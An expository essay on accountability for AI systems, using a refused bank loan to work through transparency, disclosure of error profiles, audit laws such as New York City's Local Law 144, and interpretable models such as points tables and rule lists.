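# Transparency, explainability and interpretability in AI accountability

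## What it means to be accountable for an AI system

Accountability for an AI system is a relation between people or organisations. Whoever builds or uses the system has to explain and justify their conduct to someone who can question them, judge them and impose consequences. Policy documents often list three properties as requirements for this. Transparency means that people outside the team that runs a system can get relevant information about the system, how it was made and how it is used. Explainability is the ability to explain to a particular person why the system produced an output. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how the model inside the system turns inputs into outputs. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, compared declarations from governments and other bodies and found that different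 documents very often use different terms for the same idea.

Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applicants from their answers on a form and their credit history. One applicant scores below the bank's cut-off, and a loan officer tells her the bank has refused the loan. She asks why, but the officer sees only the score, because the bank bought the model from a software company. It may be unclear who owes her an account. The officer gave her the news, the bank (the deployer of the system) chose the cut-off, and the software company (the developer) chose the data. The applicant is the decision subject, the person about whom the bank used the output. Others also have a claim to an answer. The bank's regulator, a court or the bank's own auditors may want one, and they would probably ask different questions from hers.

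### Actor and forum

Most writers on the subject start from the work of Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, by Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, summarises his account as one in which an actor must justify its conduct to a forum that supervises, questions and judges it. Either can be a group or a legal person, so a bank can be an actor and a court can be a forum. Novelli and colleagues hold that an actor cannot be its own forum, so someone who privately feels morally responsible but answers to nobody else is not accountable.

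*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) divides the accountability relation into three phases, taken from the public administration scholar Thomas Schillemans. The first is information, in which the bank tells the applicant that it used an automated score and which records went into it. The second is debate, in which she replies that one of the missed payments belongs to somebody with the same name and asks why it counted for so much. The third is judgement, in which the forum decides whether the answer is good enough and what should follow if it is not. A standard refusal letter covers the first phase at best. The applicant is also a rather weak forum by herself. She can question the bank and think badly of it, but she usually needs a regulator or a court to make it act.

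In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the core of accountability "answerability", meaning an obligation to give information about an action, to explain or justify it, and to do something afterwards, such as accepting punishment or putting things right. Reuben Binns, who writes on algorithms and political philosophy, wrote more concisely in 2018 that A is accountable to B for conduct C if A must justify C to B and may face a sanction if B finds the justification inadequate.

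The letter C stands for conduct, and a model's output is not conduct. "Your score was too low" describes an output. The bank's conduct includes buying the model, setting the cut-off, and deciding whether a person should look at borderline cases, and a full justification would have to cover those choices as well.

Novelli and colleagues report disagreement over whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. John Kaler, writing in 2002, thought that the power to punish deserved the name, if anything, more than the giving of information did, even where nobody gives any information. Writers on global politics, however, describe accountability without sanctions, because no central government exists to impose them, and an ombudsman often only recommends improvements. Novelli and colleagues treat arrangements that lack one of the elements as surrogates that still have some value.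 That seems right for the loan, because a bank that explains its decision and then carries on as before has given the applicant something, though less than accountability in Binns's sense.

Accountability often goes with delegation, where one party hands a task to another and may later ask how it went. Voters delegate to politicians, and shareholders delegate to a bank, but the loan applicant never delegated anything to the bank. Novelli and colleagues allow for this by separating the principal, who delegates, from the forum, who receives the account. Still, a bank is most naturally accountable to its owners, and its duty to answer an applicant has to come from somewhere else, usually the law.

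### The questions an account has to settle

Despite agreement on this core, definitions of accountability have multiplied. Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of accountability. An organisation that tries to be accountable in every sense at once may please no one, a problem that the political scientist Jonathan Koppell named "multiple accountabilities disorder".

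Williams and colleagues think the solution is to ask the same six questions in each case: who is accountable, to whom, for what, by which standards, why, and how. They take the first five from Bovens and his co-editors and add the last. They start with "why" because the purpose of accountability shapes the other answers, but the other questions are easier to illustrate with the loan case.

Accountability is hard to assign when many people contributed to a system. Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands and listed three other barriers to accountability: people accept software faults as inevitable, they blame "the computer", and software producers deny accountability and leave it with the customers who license their products. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure of the whole system.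 A loan officer who can only read out a score would fit that description.

Regulators can settle part of this by requiring a bank to name someone who is accountable. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, gave its examiners a framework for this purpose (OCC, 2026). Its scope includes credit decisions, and one of its six headings, oversight, covers who monitors a system and who is accountable for its use. (The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" throughout. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), an executive order of 29 September 2026 replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence".) However, the framework applies mainly to systems that generate text or act by themselves. The OCC covers ordinary scoring models in a separate bulletin on model risk.

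The bank is accountable to several parties at once. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021), following Bovens, lists five kinds of accountability relationship: political (to elected representatives), legal (to courts), administrative (to auditors and regulators), professional (to peers) and social (to individuals and civil society). The bank's relationship with the applicant is social unless she sues. These parties need information at different levels and in different formats. For example, the model's code could satisfy a technical auditor but be useless to the applicant.

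Cobbe and colleagues argue that the account should cover more than the model. Problems often begin outside it, in an organisation's purpose for using it or in bad assumptions about the people it will score. They mention Apple Card, a credit card that regulators investigated after complaints that its algorithm gave men higher credit limits than women. A customer could not have established that pattern from even a very good explanation of her own limit, because doing so takes records of many decisions and a forum with the power to demand them.

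Standards vary with the forum too. A court compares the bank's conduct with the law, while a statistician compares the model's predictions with what borrowers later did. Binns proposes a more general standard, drawn from the political idea of public reason, that the rules behind a decision should be justifiable on grounds that all reasonable people share. Suppose the model marks applicants down for shopping at a certain discount store because past customers of that store repaid less often. The statistician may accept this, but many applicants would not, and under Binns's standard they could object that the rule rests on grounds that not all reasonable people share.

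How the bank is held to account depends on the mechanism used. Williams and colleagues match mechanisms to purposes in a table with rows for law, internal hierarchy, professional judgement, politics, markets and the publication of information. Law comes with defined obligations and remedies. For internal hierarchy, they describe both the subject of the account and the standard as "not always clearly defined", which is a reason for caution about any bank that promises to deal with errors through its own chain of command.

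The word "account" has long been ambiguous. Cranefield and Oren draw on a history by Patricia Day and Rudolf Klein, who trace the ambiguity to two roots. A steward who ran an estate kept books, which an auditor could check against clear standards. An elected official in ancient Athens had to defend his conduct before the assembly ten times a year and persuade it. The bank's answer to the applicant can likewise be a record that someone could check or a story that sounds reasonable, and she may have no way of telling which she has received.

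### What accountability is for

People want accountability for different reasons, and the reason affects what kind of account they need. Cranefield and Oren take four remedies from work on public services: redress for the person affected, sanctions for those responsible, compensation for harm, and a guarantee that the failure will not happen again. Nissenbaum stressed another purpose, deterrence, since people who expect to answer for harm have a reason to prevent it. For the refused loan, these purposes are roughly as follows.

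| Purpose | What the forum has to find out | What follows if the bank's account fails |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting one decision | Which facts about the applicant went into the score, and whether they were right | The bank scores her again, or a person decides |
| Correcting the system | How the model and the cut-off treat many applicants over time | The bank changes the model, the data or the cut-off |
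| Blaming | Who made which choice, and what they knew | Criticism, dismissal or punishment |
| Compensating | Whether the bank's error caused a loss, and how large it was | The bank pays her |
| Deterring | Whether breaches come to light and cost something | A penalty that other lenders notice |

Achieving one of these does not ensure the others. If the bank deletes the stranger's missed payment from the applicant's file and grants the loan, it has corrected one decision, but whatever mixed up the two files may keep doing so. Compensation can also be owed without blame. Under strict liability, someone must pay for harm even if they were not at fault, so the forum does not need to establish what anybody knew.

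More accountability is not always better. The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, whom Cranefield and Oren cite, observed that people who expect to answer for their actions grow more cautious about change and take fewer risks. In lending, accountability meant to protect applicants would presumably lead lenders to reject more borderline applicants.

Some people value an account for more than its results. Williams and colleagues borrow a distinction from administrative law between instrumental reasons for fair procedure, which appeal to better decisions, and dignitarian reasons, which appeal to the respect owed to a person. On the dignitarian view, the bank should tell the applicant why it refused, even if the refusal was correct and nothing will change.

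### Models, inputs and parameters

What the bank can tell a forum depends partly on the kind of model it uses. A model here is a mathematical rule that turns inputs into an output. The inputs are facts about the applicant, such as her income, debts and missed payments, and the output is her score. The parameters are the numbers in the rule that determine how the inputs affect the score. In training, a computer program uses records of past borrowers to compare the model's outputs with what those borrowers did, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. The bank sets the cut-off separately, and can move it to refuse more or fewer people without changing the model.

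The simplest scoring model is a points table. Each input earns or costs a set number of points, and the total is the score:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are the inputs, each w is the number of points per unit of its input, and b is a starting value. The w's and b are the parameters. Training can set them, or a committee of lenders can agree on them. A table with ten inputs has eleven parameters, so a person can work out by hand the score and how many points a missed payment took off.

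A neural network also uses weighted sums, but it arranges many of them in layers. Each unit in the first layer adds up the inputs with its own weights, then applies a simple function to the result, such as turning every negative number into zero. The units in the next layer do the same with the first layer's results. Without that function, the layers would be equivalent to one big weighted sum, which is a points table. A small network with ten inputs and two layers of fifty units has 3,151 parameters, and the largest AI models have many billions. A person could still do the small network's arithmetic by hand, but no single parameter gives the effect of a missed payment, because that effect can change with the applicant's income, debts and everything else on the form.

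The bank is the actor in both cases. It chose the model, and a forum can ask it to justify choosing one that is hard to follow. A simple model can also be high-risk. The OCC tells its examiners that banks may classify risk by possible consequences instead of technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based program with authority to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

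### Two vocabularies

In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, released the *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) pairs each of the three properties with a question. Transparency can answer what happened in the system, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the result means to the user. In the loan case, the "what" is that the bank automatically calculated a score from certain records, and the score fell below the cut-off. The "how" is the weights and sums that produced the score. The "why" is what the score means, perhaps that too many past borrowers with similar records failed to repay. The chapter also says that accountability presupposes transparency, but it never defines accountability.

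These definitions come from the first edition, which NIST is now revising, partly for political reasons. According to the online text of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction does not mention the three properties. In April 2026 NIST published a concept note on AI in critical infrastructure, but it is for a companion profile and does not replace the framework's text. No draft of the revised framework seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the 2023 wording still stands. NIST has retitled a 2017 topic page *Super intelligence*, the new federal term, but at the end of September the page still listed the framework as the "AI Risk Management Framework".

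Machine-learning researchers often use "interpretability" and "explainability" differently from NIST. Williams and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, for whom interpretability is inherent in a model, while explainability refers to explanations produced afterwards, particularly for models too opaque to follow. A short points table is interpretable by Rudin's standard, but a large neural network is not, even if the bank sends the applicant a letter explaining its decision. The network's score could be interpretable by NIST's standard if someone can tell the applicant what it means and why she received it. NIST's "explainability", which concerns the mechanism, is in some ways closer to what Rudin calls interpretability. So a bank and a regulator could agree in writing that a lending system must be interpretable but mean quite different systems.

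From here on, interpretability has its machine-learning sense and is a property of the model. Explainability is broader than in Rudin's usage and covers any means of giving a particular person an account of an output, including reading the reasons directly from a points table. A post hoc explanation is an account that a separate method produces after the fact, without reading it from the model's own structure.

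## Transparency: what is disclosed, to whom, and what it achieves

How much disclosure helps people outside the team that runs an AI system depends on why they lack information about it. In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, distinguished three sources of opacity in machine-learning systems. An organisation may deliberately keep the details secret. People who see the details may lack the technical training to understand them. Or the model may work in a way so unlike human reasoning that even a specialist with full access cannot follow it.

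Disclosure directly solves the problem of deliberate secrecy, where the only obstacle is a refusal to share information. Cobbe and colleagues mention such a case, in which an Australian applicant could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies because the system belonged to a third party and counted as protected intellectual property.

Disclosure helps less when people lack technical training. Access to the code of the bank's model would probably help the applicant only if a regulator, a journalist or an adviser read it for her. Some writers propose teaching the public how models work. Cobbe and colleagues doubt this approach, because people care more about the purposes and outcomes of decisions than about the mathematics, and they often have no real choice about being subject to those decisions.

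Publishing a model helps least when the model itself is hard to understand. A printout of a neural network's parameters would not show anyone how a missed payment affected a score. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) point out that an organization that uses an inscrutable model can still disclose what it trained the model to predict, which data it used and how often the model is wrong. The organization also chose the model, so it had some control over how opaque its system would be.

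Cobbe and colleagues add "unwitting opacity" to Burrell's list, for cases where the people running a system never thought to record something that mattered. If a committee set the bank's cut-off at a meeting without minutes, only an earlier duty to keep records would have helped, because there are no minutes to disclose. Disclosure can also create opacity, either because an organisation deliberately hides the important facts in a mass of documents or because it never considered what readers needed and publishes the facts in a form they cannot use.

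### What a bank could disclose, and who could use it

*Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) surveys how AI researchers use the word "transparency" and finds so many meanings that policymakers and developers often talk past each other. The word can mean a readable notice about personal data or enough detail to reproduce an experiment. The paper's ideal is honest information that recipients can understand and that helps explain their own dealings with the system. By that standard, a bank that uses AI could not write a single document that serves everyone entitled to information from it.

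| Information | What it would contain in the loan case | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and purpose | The bank scores applicants automatically to predict repayment | The applicant, journalists, campaign groups |
| Training data | Which past borrowers the records cover, and who is missing | Auditors, regulators, and the bank as buyer of the model |
| Objective | The exact outcome the model predicts, such as a default within two years | Regulators, legislators, the public |
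| Error rates | How often the bank refuses people who would repay, by group | Regulators, courts, researchers, the public |
| Code or weights | The formula itself | Technical auditors and expert witnesses |
| Logs | The inputs, model version and score for one application | The applicant for her own file, ombudsmen, courts |
| Who decided what | Who bought the model, set the cut-off and approved exceptions | Courts, regulators, the bank's board |

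Disclosing that the system exists matters because an applicant who does not know that a model scored her has no reason to ask about its errors. Disclosing the model's objective matters too. If the bank had trained its model to predict profit instead of repayment, the model might favour customers who pay late and run up fees, and people could object to that without seeing any code.

Developers already have standard formats for some disclosures. A datasheet describes how a dataset was made and what it is for, and a model card gives a model's intended uses and limits. Mei and colleagues warn that requiring a disclosure does not make it useful, and that too much information can overload people and lower their trust. Privacy notices are a familiar example of disclosure that fails. They are usually in legal language and let users only agree or decline, so some users feel forced to accept while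 others wrongly believe they are in control.

### The arguments for secrecy

Organisations that want to keep a system secret usually argue that people would game it or that competitors would copy it. New York City's school officials have used both arguments to justify not telling parents how the admissions lottery works.

The law professors Cofone and Strandburg think that courts and regulators should not take these arguments for secrecy at face value. They analyse secrecy as a principal-agent problem, in which the agent's interests differ from the principal's and the principal cannot fully observe the agent's work. They treat the public as the principal, and they count private lenders as agents alongside government bodies because anti-discrimination laws and similar rules give lenders duties to the public. Calling a bank an agent is a bit of a stretch, since applicants delegated nothing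 to it, but most of the argument doesn't depend on that label. If a bank bears the risks of disclosure, such as lawsuits and bad publicity, while other people get most of the benefits, even a fairly honest bank will tend to overstate the case for secrecy.

Gaming, in their sense, means behaviour that makes people look more eligible for a good decision than they are. They argue that a disclosure seriously increases the risk of gaming only if four conditions all hold:

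1. The system relies on a loose stand-in for what the decision-maker really wants to know, which leaves room to look better without being better.
2. The disclosure concerns something that people can change about themselves in a way that improves their chances.
3. The change is worth its cost to them.
4. The change improves their result without improving their true eligibility.

The rule that marks applicants down for shopping at a discount store would meet all four conditions. An applicant who learned of it could pay in cash there and raise her score without becoming any more able to repay. Missed payments fail the fourth condition, since someone who starts paying on time really is a better risk, and age fails the second. Applicants also cannot game the training data or the objective, because the designer controls them. If a model combines hundreds of inputs, applicants may not be able to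 work out which changes would help them.

Some strategic behaviour improves decisions. If the bank showed the applicant which records it used, she could point out that the missed payment belonged to a stranger. Cofone and Strandburg call this "strategic error correction" and argue that lenders undervalue it because much of the benefit goes to someone else.

The argument for trade secrecy is that companies will not invest in better systems if rivals can copy them for free. Cofone and Strandburg partly accept this, but they think it is weak when a public body builds its own system or commissions a custom one, because the public has already paid for the innovation, either directly or through the contract. The argument is stronger for a product that a company sells to many customers, such as the bank's scoring model.

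The usual limits on trade secrets work badly for lenders' scoring systems. A rival may normally take a product apart to see how it works, or invent the same thing independently. But only the lender sees all of the thousands of separate decisions its scoring system produces, and it may be the only one with the data needed to build a competing model. The secret can therefore last much longer than the investment behind it would justify. Secrecy is also a problem for quality, because markets reward good products only if buyers can judge them, and the public cannot judge a decision system it knows nothing about.

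### Error profiles and staged disclosure

Cofone and Strandburg propose that disclosure start with a system's error profile, which shows how often the system makes each kind of error, overall and for different groups. They call a decision positive if it benefits the person concerned, so in lending, a false positive is a loan to someone who will default, and a false negative is a refusal to someone who would have repaid.

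Suppose the bank reviews 1,000 applications, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, and can establish who would have repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 564 | 102 |
| Would repay, refused (false negative) | 36 | 18 |
| Would default, approved (false positive) | 44 | 2 |
| Would default, refused | 156 | 78 |
| Total errors | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |

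The bank could truthfully announce that its model is 90% accurate for both groups. But among people who would repay, the model refuses 36 of 600 in group A (6%) and 18 of 120 in group B (15%). Among people who would default, it approves 44 of 200 in group A (22%) and 2 of 80 in group B (2.5%). Most errors in group A approve people who would default, while most errors in group B refuse people who would repay. Cofone and Strandburg call this "disparate asymmetry" and cite COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, as a real case. Its overall error rates were similar for Black and white defendants, but it was more likely to wrongly predict that Black defendants would reoffend.

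They want error profiles to be mandatory for decisions that matter to society, together with figures on outcomes by group. These numbers reveal nothing that an applicant could exploit or a competitor could copy. They also help to test the two arguments for secrecy:

- If a system makes few errors of either kind, gaming is usually difficult, because the system measures something closely connected to what matters. Trade secrecy has its best case here, since there is something worth copying.
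- If it makes many errors of both kinds, neither argument is persuasive. There is little worth stealing, and someone who changes her behaviour to get a better result may well be correcting a mistake.
- If it falls in between, the concerns can be real, and large differences between groups or between kinds of error are a reason to investigate.

One exception is a gang's secret hideout, which is an excellent sign of membership until the gang learns that the police are watching it and moves. Cofone and Strandburg also concede that a secret and gameable system is sometimes the best available because a better one would cost too much. But they expect consistency, so the bank would have trouble justifying secrecy by citing fear of gaming in group A, where it already lends to more than a fifth of the people who will default.

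Disclosure would then proceed in stages. The bank would first publish its outcomes by group, its error profile and the method used to calculate it, its data sources and its objective. The gap between the groups would create a presumption that something is wrong, which the bank could rebut with a good explanation. If it could not, a regulator could order it to disclose more, such as partly redacted code. The more sensitive details might go only to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement, or to a judge who examines them in private. Cofone and Strandburg cite a 2025 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice gave supervisory authorities a similar role. They also recommend looking at who pays the auditor, because these intermediaries can have conflicts of interest too.

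The obvious difficulty with this scheme is that banks do not know which refused applicants would have repaid, so they see their false positives but mostly miss their false negatives. A bank could review a sample of refusals more closely or lend to a few people below the cut-off, but the result would be the bank's own estimate. Cofone and Strandburg reply that a lender with no error profile has failed a minimum standard, and that anyone can count outcomes by group without knowing who would have repaid. That seems like a decent answer to a lender that refuses to measure anything, but it is less helpful against one that measures selectively, which is presumably why Cofone and Strandburg also want the methods disclosed.

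A gap between groups can also arise without bad faith. In the example, 75% of group A and 60% of group B would repay. When repayment rates differ like this, an imperfect score that means the same thing in both groups will generally still produce different error rates, so it matters a lot that the bank can rebut the presumption. Equal error profiles do not guarantee fairness either, if the records that define a "correct" decision are biased. The proposal is also still theoretical, and Cofone and Strandburg do not test it on a working disclosure regime.

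### Seeing, knowing and governing

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford raised a more general objection in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They argue that the ideal of transparency assumes that seeing inside a system lets people understand it, and that understanding it lets them govern it. Either assumption can be wrong. Someone can read a model's code without understanding what the system does in use, or understand that a practice is harmful but have no power to change it. If nothing happens after the harm becomes public, people may become more cynical.

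"Seeing without Knowing" lists ten limits of transparency. For instance, disclosure can expose vulnerable people to harm, put the burden of oversight on individuals, and go out of date when the system changes. The paper instead proposes holding systems accountable by "looking across them", at the people, institutions and technologies that together produce a result. For the loan, that would mean studying how the software company, the credit records, the cut-off and the loan officer's instructions interact, since none of them alone explains the refusal.

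Defenders of transparency have mostly responded by narrowing their claims. Nicholas Diakopoulos, whom Cofone and Strandburg quote, thinks disclosures should be designed with problems such as gaming, cost and poor understanding in mind, but does not think these problems undermine the premise of transparency. Cobbe and colleagues accept the advice to look across systems and propose keeping records from the decision to commission a system through to the investigation of its effects. Cofone and Strandburg propose sending information to bodies that can act on it.

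These replies deal fairly well with the problem that people may not understand what is disclosed, because an auditor can understand material that an applicant cannot. They do less to ensure that anyone acts on it. An auditor's report changes nothing unless someone has the power and the will to impose consequences, and no form of disclosure can supply either.

### What disclosure has achieved so far

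The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running measurement of openness in the AI industry. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which other companies build into their own products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators: 34 on the resources that go into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use and effects. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves, and the researchers compiled the information for the other six. They then gave the companies a chance to clarify their practices.

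The average score was just under 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effects this has. They often published test results, but none adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a good result is due to memorisation.

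The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so the 2024 gain has almost disappeared. However, the figures are not strictly comparable. The 2024 rise came partly from a change of method, because the researchers began asking companies for reports, which included newly published information. For 2025, the Stanford centre that hosts the index changed the indicators and made several of them stricter (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Some of the decline is still real. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published its computing power, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

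For most of its history, the index has measured what companies disclose under public pressure rather than legal duty. Five large companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suspect such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than other companies, though more open companies may also have been more willing to sign. The index gives points for disclosure, so a high score does not mean that a company behaves well or that anyone has used the information.

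New York City's Local Law 144 is a better test of a legal duty. Since July 2023, employers in the city who use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants or candidates for promotion have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, but it does not have to include error rates. If a similar rule covered the bank's loans, the bank would report approving 76% of group A and 52% of group B, a ratio of 0.68. Readers could not tell how much of the gap came from the model's mistakes. A model that made no mistakes would have had a ratio of 0.80.

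Few employers seem to have published even that much. For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that replace human discretion or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer with no published report uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law.

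For *Auditing Work*, also from 2024, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked in or around these audits. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors. The law also relied on publicity to discourage biased tools and did not ban them, so an employer could publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

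Official enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department responsible for the law had received only two complaints in the law's first two years. The department found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Most of the auditors' test calls about the law to the city's helpline never reached the right department. Relying on complaints was probably a poor strategy, because job applicants rarely complain about tools they don't know about.

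In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly found that people in the UK often do not know that AI is affecting them and their rights, and that it is unclear why AI systems produce the results they do. The committee reported after ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. It also criticised developers' freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often in a worse position to identify risks. In its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee said the right to an effective remedy is under threat when people cannot find out how a system contributed to a decision or challenge the result.

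The UK Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended mandatory transparency at every stage of an AI system's life, including a duty to state when and how organisations use systems that can significantly affect people. It also recommended a new regulator with the power to impose sanctions. The government had two months to respond. Privacy International, which campaigns for this kind of regulation and gave evidence to the inquiry, says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed without any commitments.

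## Interpretability: models whose working a person can follow

A regulator that has every parameter of the bank's model may still be unable to work out why the applicant scored below the cut-off. Whether it can depends on the model's size and structure, and on what the regulator wants to understand. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton complained that researchers often call models interpretable without saying what they mean, and distinguished three senses of the word: simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. All three, including algorithmic transparency, concern the model and how it learns, not what an organisation discloses.

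### Lipton's three senses

A model is simulatable if a person, given its inputs and parameters, can work through every calculation by hand in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" is vague, but people can hold so little in mind that very large models aren't simulatable however the word is defined.

Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. A linear model such as a points table is hard to follow if it has thousands of inputs, and Lipton points out that a small neural network could be easier. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree twelve questions deep can have 4,096 end points, but any one applicant passes through only twelve questions. She could check her own refusal in a minute, but a regulator reviewing the bank's whole lending policy would have to read thousands of branches.

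A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that someone can put into words. If the software company sold the bank a model that took off 12 points for "customer segment 7", the applicant could do the subtraction, but nobody at the bank could tell her what it was for. A survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), treats the three senses as levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable. The segment code suggests that a model can be simulatable without being decomposable, at least if simulating a model only means doing its sums.

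Algorithmic transparency means that people understand the learning procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model arrives at a single best answer, so an auditor could train the bank's linear model again on the same data and expect to get the same parameters. Nobody can give a similar proof for deep neural networks.

Lipton adds that humans have none of these properties. A loan officer can give reasons for a refusal afterwards, but nobody can inspect the brain process that led to it.

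Mittelstadt writes in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that people can currently grasp a whole model only if it is fairly simple, with few inputs, interactions and rules, or with strong linearity and monotonicity. In a linear model, each extra unit of an input changes the output by the same amount. In a monotonic model, increasing an input never reverses the direction of its effect. Two inputs interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. The number of possible interactions grows quickly as inputs are added, and ten inputs can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

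Monotonicity can also be useful in a model that nobody can read. *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2021) describes models whose design guarantees that a higher income raises the credit score if everything else stays the same. A regulator could rely on that guarantee without understanding the rest of the model.

### The loan decision as a points table

Suppose the bank's model is this table.

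| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 50 |
| Each missed payment | −15 |
| Each year in the current job, up to 10 | +1 |
| Debts below 30% of income | +10 |
| Score needed for approval | 40 |

The applicant has two missed payments on her file, has been in her job for four years and has debts equal to 35% of her income. Her score is 50 − 30 + 4 + 0 = 24, so the bank refuses her.

She can check this herself and see what would have changed the result. Suppose one of the missed payments belongs to the stranger with the same name. Without it she would score 39, and the bank would still refuse her by one point. With the record corrected, either one more year in her job or debts below 30% of her income would get her the loan.

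A regulator can learn more from the same few lines, without testing the model on any applicants. The table has no input for sex or ethnicity, and missing a payment never raises an applicant's score. Someone with debts at 29.9% of income gets ten points more than someone at 30%, which is hard to justify. The table also has a flaw in how it treats applicants with no missed payments. They have at least 50 points, so the bank will approve even someone who started work yesterday and owes five times her annual income.

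Kim and Doshi-Velez define accountability more narrowly than Bovens does, as the ability to determine whether a system behaves as promised. A points table suits that purpose very well because the table is both the model and its explanation. If the bank's log shows any score other than 24 for these inputs, the bank did not follow its table.

However, the table doesn't show why its numbers were chosen. The 15 points deducted for each missed payment might come from training on thousands of past borrowers or from a committee's guess. If the deduction were 10 points, the applicant with the corrected record would score 44 and get the loan.

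Even if the 15 points come from training, they depend on which other inputs the developer included, so they do not measure how much less reliable a missed payment makes someone. Lipton gives the example of a flu risk model in which vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. If the developer dropped debts from the loan table and retrained it, the 15 would probably change, because people with heavy debts tend to miss more payments.

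The table also leaves out whose records the developer used. They might all come from a recession, or from a region where few people like the applicant live. Kim and Doshi-Velez ask whether we would trust a clinical risk score equally if a medical student, instead of an expert doctor, had labelled the training cases. Someone likewise decided which past borrowers counted as having defaulted. A forum also cannot tell from the table whether the target was right, since a model trained to predict profit instead of repayment could have the same table.

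Real credit scoring has used similar methods. Lipton cites a 2011 report in which FICO, a large American credit-scoring company, gave interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression. This method adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. FICO's inputs included the number of late payments and the average age of a person's accounts, with the values sorted into bands.

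### Additive models and rule lists

Points tables can be too crude. The first year in a job may tell a lender much more than the ninth, but the table gives one point for each. A generalised additive model replaces the fixed points with a curve for each input:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f gives the points for every possible value of one input. Since the model only adds the results, a person can plot each f as a curve and read it separately. The loan table is a simple case, with curves that are straight lines and steps. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) gives this type of model as an example of a mostly decomposable one. A model with forty curves may not be simulatable, because few people could keep them all in mind at once.

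A common method fits the curves one at a time. The program starts with flat curves and calculates the errors on past borrowers. It adjusts the curve for missed payments to reduce those errors while keeping the others fixed, then does the same for years in the job, and repeats the cycle until the curves barely change. A penalty for sharp bends stops it from fitting random variation in the data. Some versions also allow a few pairs of inputs to interact, and a person can inspect each pair on a two-dimensional chart.

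Separate curves can help an expert notice a dangerous pattern. Lipton recounts a case in which a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have put asthma patients in danger. In an additive model, asthma has its own entry, so a doctor can see the odd result and object to it. But the curves can mislead when inputs are correlated. Older applicants have often been in their jobs longer, so the program can shift points between age and years in the job with little effect on accuracy.

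A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a person reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. The loan table can become a rule list without changing any decision:

1. If the applicant has no missed payments, approve.
2. Otherwise, if she has one missed payment, and either debts below 30% of income or at least five years in her job, approve.
3. Otherwise, if she has two missed payments, debts below 30% of income and at least ten years in her job, approve.
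4. Otherwise, refuse.

The list makes it obvious that a third missed payment always leads to refusal, while seeing this in the table takes some arithmetic. But the applicant can no longer tell how close she came. She fails both of the other conditions in rule 3, and the list doesn't show that she was 16 points short.

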